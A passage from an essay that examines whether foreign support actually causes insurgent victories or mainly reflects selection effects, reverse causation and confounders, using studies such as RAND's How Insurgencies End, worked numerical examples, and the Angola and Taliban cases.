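# Selection effects and reverse causation in the link between foreign support and insurgent success

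## How foreign support could appear to win wars it did not win

An insurgency is an organised armed struggle by a non-state group against a government or an occupying power. Many insurgents get help from abroad, such as arms, money, training, troops, diplomatic backing or a refuge across the border. Those who get it have won more often than those who do not, and many writers on guerrilla war conclude that foreign help is close to necessary for victory. The American scholar Bard O'Neill wrote in 1990 that insurgents "normally must obtain outside assistance if they are to succeed", unless the government they face is incompetent, irresolute and short of resources. Mao Zedong held that revolutionaries in every country need international support. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki quote both men in *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study of 89 insurgencies for RAND, an American research institute.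 They broadly agree, because the state-backed insurgents in their set won about two wars for every one they lost, counting only decided wars, meaning those with a clear winner.

The Dupuy Institute's *Third-Party Insurgencies* (2016), which also draws on 89 cases, contradicts the claim. It reports that outside support was not a primary driver of insurgent success. American counterinsurgency doctrine also pays little attention to outside support, as an essay in *Small Wars Journal* complains.

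Whether foreign support wins wars matters to governments deciding whether to arm foreign rebels or seal a border against them. It matters more for judging the chances of a movement that could never find an ally. The extreme case is human resistance to an AI system that dominated every state. If foreign support does win wars, such a movement starts without something most past victors needed. But if support mostly went to insurgents who were going to win anyway, the poor record of those who fought alone mainly reflects their own weakness, and a strong movement without allies could do much better than they did.

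### Terms

Connable and Libicki define insurgency broadly by its aims, which may be to overthrow a regime, expel an intruder, win greater rights or gain independence. "Rebels" and "insurgents" mean the same thing here, and the incumbent is the government or occupying power they fight. A sponsor is a foreign state that supports them. Foreign support can also come from emigrant communities, refugees and other private parties. In *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (2001), Byman, Chalk and colleagues rated states as significant providers of money, safe haven, diplomatic backing, arms, training and direct military help. Of these, they rated emigrants as significant providers only of money. A researcher who compares state-backed insurgents with all others therefore groups insurgents who live on emigrants' donations with those who receive no foreign support.

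Sanctuary is territory where insurgents can rest, train and regroup beyond the incumbent's reach. It is voluntary when the host state permits it or, in Connable and Libicki's classification, merely tolerates it, and involuntary when the host lacks the power to end it. As involuntary cases, Byman and colleagues cite the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, which had a haven in Tajikistan because the Tajik government did not control its own borders, and the Palestinian groups that a weak Lebanese state could not defeat. Insurgents can also create an internal sanctuary in the country where they fight, as Mao's guerrillas did in regions of China where they were popular, but only external sanctuary counts as foreign support.

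### Four explanations of one pattern

The war in Angola fits all four explanations that follow. Several movements fought Portuguese colonial rule there from the 1960s. One of them, the MPLA, had steady Soviet backing and took power in 1975. Another, Jonas Savimbi's UNITA, received aid from at least a dozen governments, but none supported it for long, and it was defeated after Savimbi died in an ambush in 2002. Connable and Libicki attribute the difference to the aid, arguing that consistent support allowed the MPLA to eclipse UNITA.

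One view is that foreign support causes victory. When South African troops invaded Angola in 1975 on UNITA's side, Soviet tanks, rockets and aircraft and thousands of Cuban soldiers turned the war the MPLA's way. *Civil War Termination* (2013) traced how 30 randomly chosen civil wars ended and found fairly strong evidence that changes in foreign intervention commonly end wars by shifting the military balance. The study does not show how many of the winners would have lost without their sponsors.

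Sponsors also choose which groups to support. In the mid-1970s UNITA had perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 fighters and its rivals had three or four times as many, so a foreign power looking for the next rulers of Angola had reason to pass UNITA over. Picking likely winners in this way makes support look more effective than it is. Sponsors may instead back the weaker side. France, West Germany and South Africa supported UNITA and its partner, the FNLA, against an MPLA that was already stronger, and their clients lost. A researcher who counts UNITA simply as a supported group that failed will underestimate what aid can do. Both patterns are selection effects, because the supported and unsupported groups already differed before any aid arrived, in ways that affect who wins.

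Reverse causation can also create this appearance, because success attracts support. China trained Savimbi in 1964 and sent UNITA a few weapons, but Connable and Libicki describe China as a fickle sponsor that moved from one insurgent group to another as their fortunes rose and fell. Refuge can follow success too, since a group that already dominates a region is better placed to hold a base there. David Galula, a French officer whose writings shaped modern counterinsurgency, thought that outside support should come in the middle to later stages of an insurgency, because rebels lose their self-reliance when support comes too easily. If sponsors follow that advice, they help only groups that have already survived the early years, when many others fail.

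The remaining explanation is a confounder, a third factor that raises both the chance of support and the chance of victory. The obvious candidate is a weak government, which encourages foreign rivals to intervene and is likely to lose to its rebels whether or not the intervention contributes much. The collapse of Portuguese rule in Angola in 1974, for example, opened the way for the rebels to take power and also drew in foreign money and arms. O'Neill exempts insurgents who face incompetent governments from the need for outside help, so anyone testing his claim has to know how competent each government was.

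These explanations can apply together, and in Angola all four probably did to some degree. A study of the general pattern can hope to establish how much of the difference in win rates each one explains.

### The missing half of every case

Foreign support caused a victory only if the same insurgents would have lost the same war without it. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so historians can only argue about it. Connable and Libicki judge that without Chinese and Soviet aid, North Vietnam could at best have kept up an ongoing and perhaps low-level insurgency. They also think that Savimbi would possibly, even probably, have overtaken his Angolan rivals if China had committed itself fully to him in 1966. The judgement about Vietnam is much better supported because the aid was enormous, and China may have had 150,000 or more troops in the country at the peak in 1967. The judgement about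 Angola rests on reports that Savimbi was a competent leader.

Nobody can rerun the supported insurgencies without support, so researchers use the win rate of unsupported insurgencies to estimate how often the supported ones would have won without it. This statistical comparison is fair only if the supported groups, left alone, would have won about as often as the unsupported groups did. Connable and Libicki warn in their summary that their findings are correlative and not necessarily causative, and in their glossary they call it nearly impossible to prove that any single event caused an insurgency's outcome by itself. Yet they also write in the summary that withdrawal of state sponsorship "cripples" an insurgency, which is a causal claim.

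### A worked example

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 200 insurgencies, 100 are strong and 100 are weak. Without foreign support, the strong ones would win 60% of the time and the weak ones 10%. Foreign states support 100 of the 200.

In case A, foreign support has no effect on who wins, but sponsors prefer to back likely winners, so they support 80 strong groups and 20 weak ones. Of these, 48 strong groups and 2 weak groups win, a success rate of 50%. Of the 20 strong and 80 weak groups without support, 12 strong groups and 8 weak groups win, a success rate of 20%. Comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that support raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points.

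In Case B, sponsors favor weak groups instead of strong ones, and their support raises any group's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. They support 20 strong groups and 80 weak ones. The strong groups win 80% of the time, for 16 victories, and the weak ones win 30% of the time, for 24, so supported groups win 40% overall. The unsupported groups, 80 strong and 20 weak, win 50%, so the aid looks harmful even though it improved every recipient's chance of winning.

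In case C, support again adds 20 percentage points to a group's chance of winning, and sponsors again prefer strong groups to weak ones by 80 to 20. Supported groups win 70% of the time and unsupported groups 20%, a gap of 50 points, which is two and a half times the true effect.

| Case | True effect of support | Who gets it | Supported groups win | Unsupported groups win | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
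| A | none | 80 strong, 20 weak | 50% | 20% | +30 points |
| B | +20 points | 20 strong, 80 weak | 40% | 50% | −10 points |
| C | +20 points | 80 strong, 20 weak | 70% | 20% | +50 points |

One identity covers all three cases:

*apparent effect = true effect on the supported groups + their head start*

The head start is the win rate that the supported groups would have had without help, minus the win rate of the groups that got none. It is 50% minus 20%, or 30 points, in cases A and C, and 20% minus 50%, or −30 points, in case B. Adding the head start to the actual effect of support gives the apparent effect, which is 0 + 30 = 30 points in case A, 20 − 30 = −10 in case B and 20 + 30 = 50 in case C. A count of wins and losses shows only the apparent effect.

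The example also bears on the claim that foreign support is "close to necessary". In case A, no insurgency needs a sponsor to win, even though only one unsupported insurgency in five wins, which looks like good evidence that rebels do need one. A strong movement that could not get a sponsor for some outside reason would still win 60% of the time. In case B, the win rate of unsupported groups misleads in the opposite direction. Half of them win, but a weak movement without support would have only a one-in-ten chance.

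The same arithmetic describes a confounder if "strong" means "facing a weak government." Reverse causation depends on timing, so suppose again that help changes nothing. Of the 200 insurgencies, 70 will win and 130 will lose. By the fifth year, incumbents have crushed 80 of the eventual losers, and none of the eventual winners has won yet. Sponsors then help half of the 120 remaining groups, chosen at random. Those 60 groups include 35 future winners, a rate of 58%. The other 140 groups, 80 of them already defeated, also include 35, a rate of 25%. The supported groups' win rate is 33 percentage points higher even though the help had no effect. Researchers who record support only once per war cannot detect this. The survey form for *How Insurgencies End*, for instance, includes the question "Did the conflict involve sanctuary in another country?" and allows one yes-or-no answer for the whole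 war.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The natural remedy is to compare groups of equal strength. In case C, strong groups win 80% of the time with support and 60% without it, and weak groups win 30% and 10%, so both comparisons give the true effect of 20 points. This works only if the researcher measures strength as it stood before the aid arrived, since a group may be recorded as strong because a sponsor armed it. There must also be overlap, meaning comparable groups both with and without support. If sponsors in case C had helped all 100 strong groups and no weak ones, the win rates would be 80% and 10%, and more data of that kind could not show whether support had added 20 points to the strong groups' win rate or nothing. Even with overlap, an average effect can mislead because support may help some groups more than others. The totals in case C would still be 70% and 20% if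 support added 25 points for strong groups and nothing for weak ones.

Studying which groups sponsors choose can show whether raw counts of wins and losses overstate the effect of support, as they would if sponsors favoured strong groups, or understate it, as they would if sponsors favoured weak ones. *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham, 2011) found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to get support, which fits neither case neatly.

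The order of events helps show whether sanctuary strengthened an insurgency. A refuge may have made insurgents strong if they grew after obtaining it, but if they were already growing, their strength may have secured the refuge. Involuntary sanctuary seems to be a cleaner test because no host government picked the group, though it is still imperfect because a weak host cannot expel a strong group.

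Statistical models that adjust for strength compare like with like across many wars at once, but they can't adjust for facts that nobody recorded. Malis, Querubin and Satyanath (2020), in *Persistent Failure*, a review of research on foreign intervention of every kind, stress that states consider the likely consequences when deciding whether to intervene. A sponsor's intelligence officers may know that a rebel commander is gifted or that the army facing him is about to mutiny, and a data set compiled decades later may contain neither fact. Researchers can also mistake groups that received secret aid for groups that fought alone. Support can also affect which wars take place. A government that expects its opponents to receive overwhelming foreign help may concede before fighting starts, which would keep the most effective support out of the data. Opponents who expect a rescue may start wars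 they would otherwise have avoided.

A better test would be a natural experiment, in which support changes for reasons unrelated to the rebels' prospects. A sponsor that stops its aid because of a crisis at home provides something close to one, because the same insurgency can be compared with and without support. The test is worthless if the sponsor left because its clients were already losing. Malis and colleagues found few natural experiments in this field, but they report that the studies using them reached broadly the same conclusions as cruder studies. They doubt that non-random choice is the main reason interventions so often seem to fail. That is some reason not to attribute everything to selection. But the natural experiments they describe concern peacekeepers, election observers, development and food aid, military aid to governments and the bombing of Vietnam, and none of them tests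 the effect of arms or refuge on rebels' success.

A single clear case of insurgents winning without foreign help refutes the claim that such help is strictly necessary for victory. Testing the weaker claim, that victories without it are rare, requires counting the insurgents who fought alone and lost, and knowing something about why each unsupported group had no sponsor. The records list a group as unsupported whether it declined help because it was already winning or no foreign state thought it worth arming.

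## Which rebels foreign states choose to support

Foreign states pass over many rebel groups that are too weak to threaten a government, but they don't always support the strongest ones either. The strongest groups often manage without foreign support, and some sponsors care less about whether the rebels win than about how much the war harms a rival. Rebels without a sponsor are therefore a mix of very weak groups and groups strong enough to fight alone. Whether raw win rates overstate or understate the value of foreign support depends a good deal on the proportion of each.

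### Why help goes to moderately strong groups

Salehyan and colleagues treat sponsorship as a problem of delegation. The sponsor hands part of a conflict to rebels whose conduct is hard to monitor and who may use the weapons for their own purposes. Support depends on both the state's decision to offer it and the group's decision to accept it with the conditions attached. On this account, moderately strong groups were the most likely to receive support because states are likely to offer it to them and they are likely to accept.

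States have reason to avoid sponsoring very weak groups, which may be unable to sustain a campaign even with help, and they do seem to look at performance. In *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, Rubin and Malone (2024) cite the rebel victory at Saratoga as a turning point in France's decision to assist the American Revolution. France had already been sending arms in secret, and it openly allied with the rebels after the battle. Rubin and Malone also cite analysts in the Carter administration, who wanted to back Afghan groups with a record of military success. Where success brings more aid, a historian who credits the aid with everything the rebels achieved partly reverses cause and effect.

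Foreign support has drawbacks for rebels. A sponsor may require a group to drop aims that conflict with its own, or to hand over information that could later be used against the group. Support can also damage the group's standing at home. *Indirect Governance at War* (Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl 2022) describes a Congolese rebel movement, the RCD, that fought with heavy Rwandan material and troop support under the supervision of the Rwandan army. It had military success, but most of the local population saw it as an instrument of Rwandan occupation. Training, refuge and foreign troops give a sponsor the most control and do the most damage to a group's local standing, while money and weapons leave rebels freer. A group that can already pay and arm its fighters from domestic sources has little reason to accept a sponsor's conditions. Sponsors also have reason to be wary of strong groups, which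 can more easily ignore them.

When sponsors prefer moderately strong groups, a raw comparison of supported and unsupported groups can overstate or understate the effect of support, depending on how many of the unsupported groups are weak and how many are strong. Suppose that without help weak groups win 10% of the time, moderate groups 30% and strong groups 60%, and that sponsors support only the moderate ones. If one in five of the unsupported groups is strong and the rest are weak, the unsupported groups win 20% of the time, and the comparison overstates the effect of support by 10 points. If two in five are strong, the unsupported groups win 30% of the time and the comparison is unbiased. If three in five are strong, the unsupported groups win 40% of the time, and the comparison understates the effect by 10 points.

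So we can tell the direction of the error from the finding about moderate strength only if we also know how many strong groups have no sponsor. Rubin and Malone note that most armed groups disappear before they get beyond small-scale violence. If we count all of those groups, weak groups must heavily outnumber strong ones, and the first of the three mixtures looks closest to the truth.

### Sponsors who want to drain a rival

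A different motive leads some states to support groups with no prospect of winning. Qiu (2022) presents a mathematical model of this motive in *State Support for Rebels and Interstate Bargaining*. In the model, a government has a limited budget for threats at home and abroad. Fighting rebels uses up part of that budget, so the government has less to spend on resisting a foreign rival, and the rival gets better terms in their dispute. A rival that sponsors the rebels therefore benefits whether or not they take power.

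Qiu concludes from the model that sponsors should prefer weaker groups and give them more support. Helping any group reduces the sponsor's own military strength, but the same sacrifice takes more out of the target's budget when the group is weak. The article's main example is Iran's support during the Cold War for the Kurdistan Democratic Party, which was fighting the government of Iraq. The party was too weak to win. It was also leftist, while Iran was then a close American ally, and the party's success might have encouraged Kurdish rebellion inside Iran.

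A model of this kind shows that the motive would be enough to produce support, and the Kurdish case shows that it plausibly has done so at least once, but neither shows how often this happens. Qiu also accepts that states are more likely to help groups that share their preferences or fight the target skilfully, so the model does not predict that states ignore quality. The conflict with Salehyan and colleagues may also be smaller than it looks, because a group can be moderately strong for an insurgency and still have no hope of capturing the capital.

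If sponsors often back rebels to drain a rival state, supported rebels would lose more often for two reasons. First, some would have been weak before they received aid, which researchers can correct for by comparing groups of equal strength. Second, a sponsor that wants a long, expensive war may send enough aid to keep the rebels fighting but too little for them to win. This lowers the true effect of the aid, and correcting for rebel strength will not remove that reduction. A poor record for such aid would be little evidence of what rebels could do with a sponsor that wanted them to win.

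### Rivalry, kin abroad and aid to the government

Salehyan and colleagues found that support was also more likely in cases of international rivalry, where the rebels had a constituency in other countries, and where the government received foreign support. Each of these conditions can affect who wins independently of the sponsor's aid, and they don't all favor the same side.

Of the factors that influence which rebels states support, rivalry has the most evidence. Maoz and San-Akca (2012), in *Rivalry and State Support of Non-State Armed Groups*, studied 175 armed groups and 83 states that supported them between 1946 and 2001. States were more likely to cooperate with groups operating against their rivals. They were also more likely to do so when they were dissatisfied with the status quo and when the risk of retaliation was manageable. A government with a hostile neighbour has to keep troops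 on the border, so the rebels it faces may do better even if the neighbour sends them nothing. A raw comparison of supported and unsupported rebels would then overstate the effect of aid. But a government that has been under threat for decades may have built a larger army in response.

The result about retaliation suggests a clearer direction of bias. If states prefer targets that cannot retaliate, supported rebels will tend to face weaker governments, and their wins will make support look more effective than it is. Rubin and Malone's results fit this. The most important predictors of sponsorship in their data were the wealth of the countries around the target state and whether the target was in a militarised dispute with another state. Groups in poor neighbourhoods were much more likely to find a sponsor, and governments there are often poor themselves and so easier to defeat.

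Rivalry between states is useful to researchers because it can lead a state to arm rebels for reasons that have little to do with the rebels' own merits. Support given because the government has quarrelled with a neighbouring country is closer to random than support that follows a victory like Saratoga, although the quarrel may also weaken the government in other ways.

Kin abroad are likely to make state support look more effective than it is. A group with relatives across the border can draw recruits, donations and shelter from them without any state's involvement, and if the data record only state support, the effects of this help will be attributed to the state. Kin ties are also related to rebels' aims, because groups with kin across a border often speak for a minority, and a minority that wants to secede is fighting a different kind of war from a movement that wants to take the capital.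 Siegel (2018), in *How Rebels' Goals Affect the Provision and Impact of Military Support*, hypothesises that movements seeking to overthrow the central government are most likely to get support from states militarily stronger than that government. If so, comparing well-backed with poorly backed rebels partly means comparing revolutions with secessions.

Rebels with foreign support more often fight governments that also receive foreign aid, so a raw comparison with unsupported rebels understates how much the aid to rebels helped. Suppose that aid to rebels raises their chance of winning by 20 percentage points, aid to the government lowers it by 15, and the two always occur together. Supported rebels would then win only 5 percentage points more often than unsupported ones.

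The right figure depends on why aid to rebels and aid to governments go together. In the later stages of the Angolan war, when the MPLA was the government, American and South African support for UNITA brought in Soviet and Cuban support for the MPLA that roughly preserved the balance. If aid to rebels regularly provokes a response like this, a sponsor that starts giving aid can expect the 5-point gain, though it would get 20 points if no other state aided the government in response. A statistical model that holds aid to the government constant estimates the 20-point figure. If the government would have received foreign help anyway, the 20-point figure is the better answer to both questions.

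Some governments can also deter foreign states from supporting their rebels. Johnson, Leeds and Savun (2024), in *Alliances and Civil War Intervention*, examined interventions between 1975 and 2017 and found that states bound to a government by a nonaggression or neutrality pact were less likely to support its opponents. States with a defence pact were more likely to send the government troops and other help. Even a capable group may therefore lack a sponsor because of its enemy's diplomacy. Such groups may still be a poor test of what strong rebels can do alone, because a government skilled at making pacts may also have defence pacts. If foreign troops helped defeat the rebels, the lack of a sponsor would look more damaging than it was.

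### The rebels' side of the choice

Rebels also look for sponsors and turn some down. Maoz and San-Akca model support as cooperation that both sides deliberately choose, and San-Akca (2016), in *States in Disguise*, extends the idea to 455 groups over more than sixty years. According to the book, states are most likely to support rebels when facing internal and external threats at the same time, and rebels select strong states and democracies as sponsors. Both sides look for partners who share their ethnic, religious or ideological ties.

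If rebels compete for the best sponsors, the most promising groups will probably get them. Comparing rebels who have a rich sponsor with those who have a poor one then has the same defect as comparing rebels with and without support. A finding that rebels who receive more aid win more often would also have this defect.

Rebels often obtain support from foreign states that did not choose to give it. Ncube (2017), reviewing *States in Disguise*, reports that San-Akca's study covers 355 cases in which states deliberately supported rebels and 342 in which rebels obtained support by default. Theories about whom sponsors prefer can explain only the first kind, a little over half of the total. In the other cases, the rebels chose the state, and they needed to be able to operate in a country whose government had not decided to help them, which is itself a sort of strength. The split between the two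 kinds depends on how sponsorship is defined. Rubin and Malone, for instance, count refuge as sponsorship only where there is evidence that the host state intended to provide it.

A sponsor may help create the group it supports. Rhodesia and South Africa helped form Renamo to press Mozambique's government to stop supporting the movements fighting white rule in their own countries. Researchers usually ask how the same insurgents would have done without their sponsor, but without Rhodesia and South Africa, Renamo might not have existed. Other groups inherit a sponsor, as Al-Shabaab in Somalia did when it split from the Islamic Courts Union and kept Eritrea's support. A data set will list all of these as supported groups, alongside rebels whom a foreign intelligence service vetted and chose.

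### When most rebels have a patron

All this assumes that sponsors are selective, but they seem to have become less so over the long run. In *The Arsenal Of Insurrection*, Grauer and Tierney (2018) collected data on foreign aid to rebels over the last two centuries and found that a group's chance of receiving it rose from about one in five to about four in five. The typical sponsor also changed, from great powers to lesser states and then to nonstate actors. Grauer and Tierney attribute these changes to great-power competition, the spread of the norm of national self-determination, and globalisation.

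Those causes have little to do with the merits of a particular rebel group. If most of the growth in aid came from changes in world politics, many groups that received help in the late twentieth century would have received none in the nineteenth, even with the same fighters and leaders. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that sponsors pick winners, in which foreign states mostly support groups that would have won anyway.

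Selection still distorts the comparison when most rebels get aid, but mainly through the groups left out. Take 100 groups, half of them strong with a 60% chance of winning and half weak with a 10% chance, and suppose that support has no effect. If sponsors help only 20 groups, all strong, the supported groups win 60% of the time and the rest about 29%. If sponsors help 80 groups, including all the strong ones, the supported groups win about 41% of the time and the rest 10%. The false gap is 31 points in both cases. In the second case, the supported groups are close to the overall average of 35%, and most of the gap comes from the 20 weak groups without sponsors. The excluded groups might instead be strong ones that needed no help, and then the gap would reverse. When few groups lack support, the comparison therefore depends heavily on which groups they are and why they had no sponsor.

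Since the nineteenth century, rebels have become more likely both to receive foreign support and to win. This creates another problem for studies that pool cases from different periods, because they compare many unsupported rebels from a time when rebels usually lost with many supported rebels from a time when they won more often. Aid may have caused part of that improvement, but so may the norm of self-determination, which could both encourage foreign help and weaken a colonial power's will to hold on. Comparing rebels only with others from the same period removes this error but leaves few unsupported groups in the later period.

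The figure of four in five depends on what one counts. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl estimate that roughly half of rebel groups have support from foreign governments. Rubin and Malone find sponsorship in only 26% of their cases, because they include many groups that hardly fought.

### Armed groups that never reached civil war

Most data on rebels begin when a conflict passes a threshold of violence, commonly 25 battle deaths in a year and sometimes 100 or 1,000, so they omit groups that fail before then. Rubin and Malone use the Armed Groups Dataset, which covers groups above and below the threshold between 1970 and 2012. Their analysis includes 1,198 groups in 1,274 conflicts, each between one group and one government. They count a group as sponsored if a foreign state willingly gave it material, financial, territorial or political support at any time in its history. They do not count direct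 intervention by foreign troops.

| | Reached civil war | Never reached civil war | Share reaching civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | 169 | 159 | 52% |
| Not sponsored | 91 | 855 | 10% |

Rubin and Malone contrast two explanations for the 42-point gap. Sponsorship may give groups the means to fight a war they could not otherwise have fought, or states may choose to sponsor organised and capable groups that would have escalated anyway.

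They find that, apart from regional conditions, the traits that mattered most for gaining a sponsor were a political wing, a religious tie to a potential sponsor, and founding members with combat experience, such as former soldiers or rebels. Groups were also more likely to be sponsored if they had ethnic kin in a neighbouring state or major power, or drew their members from refugees or other displaced people. Sponsors therefore seem to favour groups with visible organisation and skill, which supports a mild version of the idea that they pick likely winners.

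Rubin and Malone then ask whether sponsorship helps to predict civil war once the group and neighbourhood traits that predict sponsorship are known. They fitted three models to 1,082 of the conflicts, using only those traits, only sponsorship, or both, and tested them on the remaining 192. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen group that reached civil war than to a randomly chosen group that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Sponsorship alone scored 0.72, the traits alone scored 0.897, and the two together scored 0.921. Rubin and Malone see little evidence that sponsorship has substantial explanatory value of its own.

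Their figures support a weaker conclusion, that the traits explain a large part of the link between sponsorship and civil war but leave a substantial part unexplained. In their table for the original 1,082 conflicts, adding sponsorship lowers the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 782.47 to 691.85. They write that this does not improve the fit significantly, but by the usual standard for models of this type, a fall of about 4 from adding a single variable would be statistically significant. The gain in AUC is small partly because the traits had already brought the score close to its maximum. Sponsorship closed nearly a quarter of the remaining distance, although that fraction is uncertain with only 192 test cases.

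Nobody can tell from these data whether sponsorship caused the remainder. The data set does not record when support began, so sponsorship may have come after the war started. Sponsors may also know things about a group that the data set does not record. The remainder could also understate the effect of sponsorship, because a sponsor may have encouraged its client to set up a political wing, and adjusting for the wing would then remove part of that effect.

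San-Akca's data provide some evidence on whether support came before success. Rubin and Malone calculate from them that, of 126 foreign-supported groups that fought civil wars between 1970 and 2010, 81 (64%) first received support before the conflict reached 25 battle deaths. Success in the civil war cannot have first attracted the sponsors of those groups, though it could have attracted the sponsors of the other 45.

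The table also reveals a problem for every study that begins with groups already at war, as most studies of who wins do. Of the 946 groups without a sponsor, only 91, or about one in ten, reached civil war, compared with about half of those with one. The unsponsored groups that reached war had therefore passed a much stricter selection. If sponsorship helps some mediocre groups reach war, the unsponsored groups at war will be unusually tough by comparison, and comparing win rates will understate the effect of support. If sponsorship doesn't help any groups reach war, sponsored and unsponsored groups both get there on their own quality, and this particular bias largely disappears. Rubin and Malone's two explanations therefore have different implications for bias, which grows the more sponsorship helps groups reach war.

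### Who rebels when they expect intervention

Foreign states can influence which rebel groups enter the sample before any group forms or weapons arrive. In *Preventing Civil War*, Cunningham (2016) argues that an overwhelming intervention can leave one side with essentially no chance of victory. Dissidents who expect such an intervention on the government's side don't start a civil war. The government feels safe and represses more, and the resulting anger leads to other kinds of dissent. Rubin and Malone take from this work the example of Bolivian dissidents during the Cold War, who feared American support for their government, saw violent insurgency as futile and turned to nonviolent tactics.

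Cunningham tests the argument on states in hierarchical relationships and finds that those more subordinate to a stronger power have fewer civil wars, more repression and more dissent of other kinds. All three results fit deterrence. There may be fewer civil wars because great powers prefer clients that were already stable, but that does not as easily explain why these clients would also have more protest. Most of the dissidents who did not rebel would have lost had they fought, and many would have had no sponsor. Because they are missing from the records, rebels who fight alone appear more successful.

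When movements expect foreign support, more of them rebel, and comparing supported with unsupported rebels understates the effect of support. Suppose four movements would have chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of winning without help, and each rebels only if it thinks its chance is at least 30%. In a country where no movement expects foreign help, the last two rebel, and their average chance is 35%. In another country with four identical movements, all of them correctly expect support that will raise their chances by 20 percentage points. All four rebel, with an average chance of 45%. Supported rebels win only 10 points more often than unsupported ones, half the true effect, because the expectation of support led weaker movements to rebel.

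The error reverses if the promised help never comes. Weak movements that rebelled in expectation of it are recorded as unsupported, and their defeats make fighting alone look less successful than it is for movements that never expected help.

### Which way the bias runs

Among all armed groups, the raw gap in success rates between supported and unsupported rebels almost certainly overstates the effect of support. Of the 946 unsponsored groups in Rubin and Malone's data, 855 never produced 25 battle deaths in a year, and even with the aid sponsors usually send, few of those could have beaten a government.

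Counts of wins and losses rarely include armed groups that never reached civil war. Among insurgencies already at war, it is much less certain that selection makes foreign support look more effective than it is. This still seems somewhat more likely than not, since sponsors favour organised groups in poor regions and prefer to act against governments that cannot easily retaliate. However, supported rebels more often face governments that also have foreign help, and strong rebels can refuse support. Groups that reached war without a sponsor also had more difficulty getting there, so they may have been stronger to begin with. The bias is probably smaller than in a count of all armed groups, and it could even make support look less effective than it is. These studies cannot measure its size because they explain which groups get support or reach civil war, not which groups win.

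Researchers could narrow this down if they knew how strong each group was when support first arrived and which offers rebels turned down. But the past strength of small clandestine organisations is difficult to reconstruct, and states and rebels both have reasons to keep rejected offers secret.

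## Whether sanctuary makes insurgents strong or strong insurgents obtain sanctuary

Arms and money reach rebels only when someone sends them, but rebels can take refuge in a country without its government's consent. Whether a group has a sanctuary therefore depends partly on whether it is strong enough to stay where the government does not want it.

Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, observe that the terrorist organisations that posed the greatest threat for the longest time, such as the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam in Sri Lanka, all had a safe haven, whatever their ideology, size or goals. The havens may have kept these groups alive, or perhaps only formidable groups could keep a haven for so long. The observation also lacks a comparison with groups that failed early, many of which may have had havens too. Salehyan (2006), in *Rebels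 Without Borders*, a doctoral dissertation on civil wars, found that 55% of rebel groups used territory outside the state they were fighting, so having a foreign base is not unusual.

### How refuge could follow from strength, or strength from refuge

If sanctuary makes insurgents strong, it does so by limiting what a government's army can do to them. A state can usually outgun any rebel group inside its own borders, but Salehyan argues that this advantage largely ends at the frontier, because an army that crosses it risks a conflict with the neighbour. A beaten group that gets across can replace its losses, train recruits and choose when to return, as Greek communists did from Yugoslavia in 1948. Meanwhile the government has to guard the whole border all the time.

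Liberia is Salehyan's leading example. On 24 December 1989, a few dozen of Charles Taylor's rebels, lightly armed, invaded from Ivory Coast against an army of thousands. Members of two ethnic groups that felt alienated by President Samuel Doe's government joined them, and the regime collapsed within months. A force that small could not have compelled Ivory Coast to shelter it, so the rebels did not gain this sanctuary through military strength. But a government that fell so quickly to a few dozen invaders and their new recruits was probably already fragile, and it might have fallen to rebels based elsewhere.

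Insurgents can also obtain sanctuary because they are already strong. A weak host government may want an armed group to leave, but removing it could mean a battle the government might lose. Police can arrest the leaders of a small group, so the groups that stay against the government's wishes tend to be the ones that were hard to remove. Willing hosts are also selective, because sheltering rebels invites retaliation, and they may accept that risk only for rebels with good prospects.

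Byman and colleagues attribute part of the African National Congress (ANC)'s success relative to the rival Pan Africanist Congress to havens in Mozambique, which the Pan Africanist Congress lacked. This is a better comparison than most because both movements fought the same South African government, but the movements themselves differed. If Mozambique sheltered the ANC because it was already the more promising of the two, the ANC might have outdone its rival without the havens.

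Checking whether refuge or strength came first can help, but it can also mislead, because something other than refuge may have changed between a group's flight and its recovery. Historians also pay more attention to exiles who return victorious than to those who don't. The Rwandan Patriotic Front recruited among Tutsi refugees in Uganda and overthrew Rwanda's government in 1994. Members of the fallen regime then set up bases across the border in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, but never retook the country.

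### The Taliban from 2001 to 2006

Connable and Libicki's RAND study describes the Taliban finding refuge before regaining strength. American and Northern Alliance forces shattered the movement's military organisation in 2001, and the survivors fled to Pakistan, to Quetta and the tribal areas along the border, much of which Pakistani forces did not enter. By 2006 they had recovered enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan. When they fled, they were also poorly placed to force Pakistan to accept them.

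The dates rule out the simplest form of reverse causation, but not selection. Before their fall, the Taliban had dominated more than 90% of Afghanistan, and Byman and colleagues, writing at that time, describe Pakistan as a sponsor that was trying to win them international recognition. The Pakistanis who took them in were sheltering an old client that had nearly won a civil war and might do so again. They might have been less willing to shelter a beaten militia with no such record. Past success may therefore have helped the Taliban obtain refuge, even though they were weak when they needed it.

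Many things besides refuge could explain the Taliban's recovery. Connable and Libicki point to support among Pashtuns who felt alienated from both the Afghan and the Pakistani governments, a toned-down religious message that some rural Afghans had learned to respect, and drug income. They also cite media reports that elements of the Pakistani government were still giving the Taliban money and supplies in 2009. If such aid began earlier, its effect is hard to separate from that of sanctuary. The new Afghan government was also weak, and it might have lost southern districts even to rebels based entirely inside the country.

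Connable and Libicki think losing sanctuary in Pakistan would have hurt the Taliban badly. Fighters would have had to fall back on semi-isolated bases inside Afghanistan, with less chance to recover over the winter and without one of their main supply hubs and their best recruiting grounds. But they add in a footnote that the loss would not have mattered without an active campaign against the Taliban in southern and eastern Afghanistan, because the fighters could have moved back into Kandahar and other towns.

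That condition matters for the years before 2006, when much of the south had few foreign troops. Pakistan probably saved the Taliban from destruction in 2001 and 2002, when their enemies were hunting them. It is less clear that they still needed Pakistan as much in 2005, and the speed of their return may have had more to do with conditions in Afghanistan.

### Palestinian groups in Lebanon

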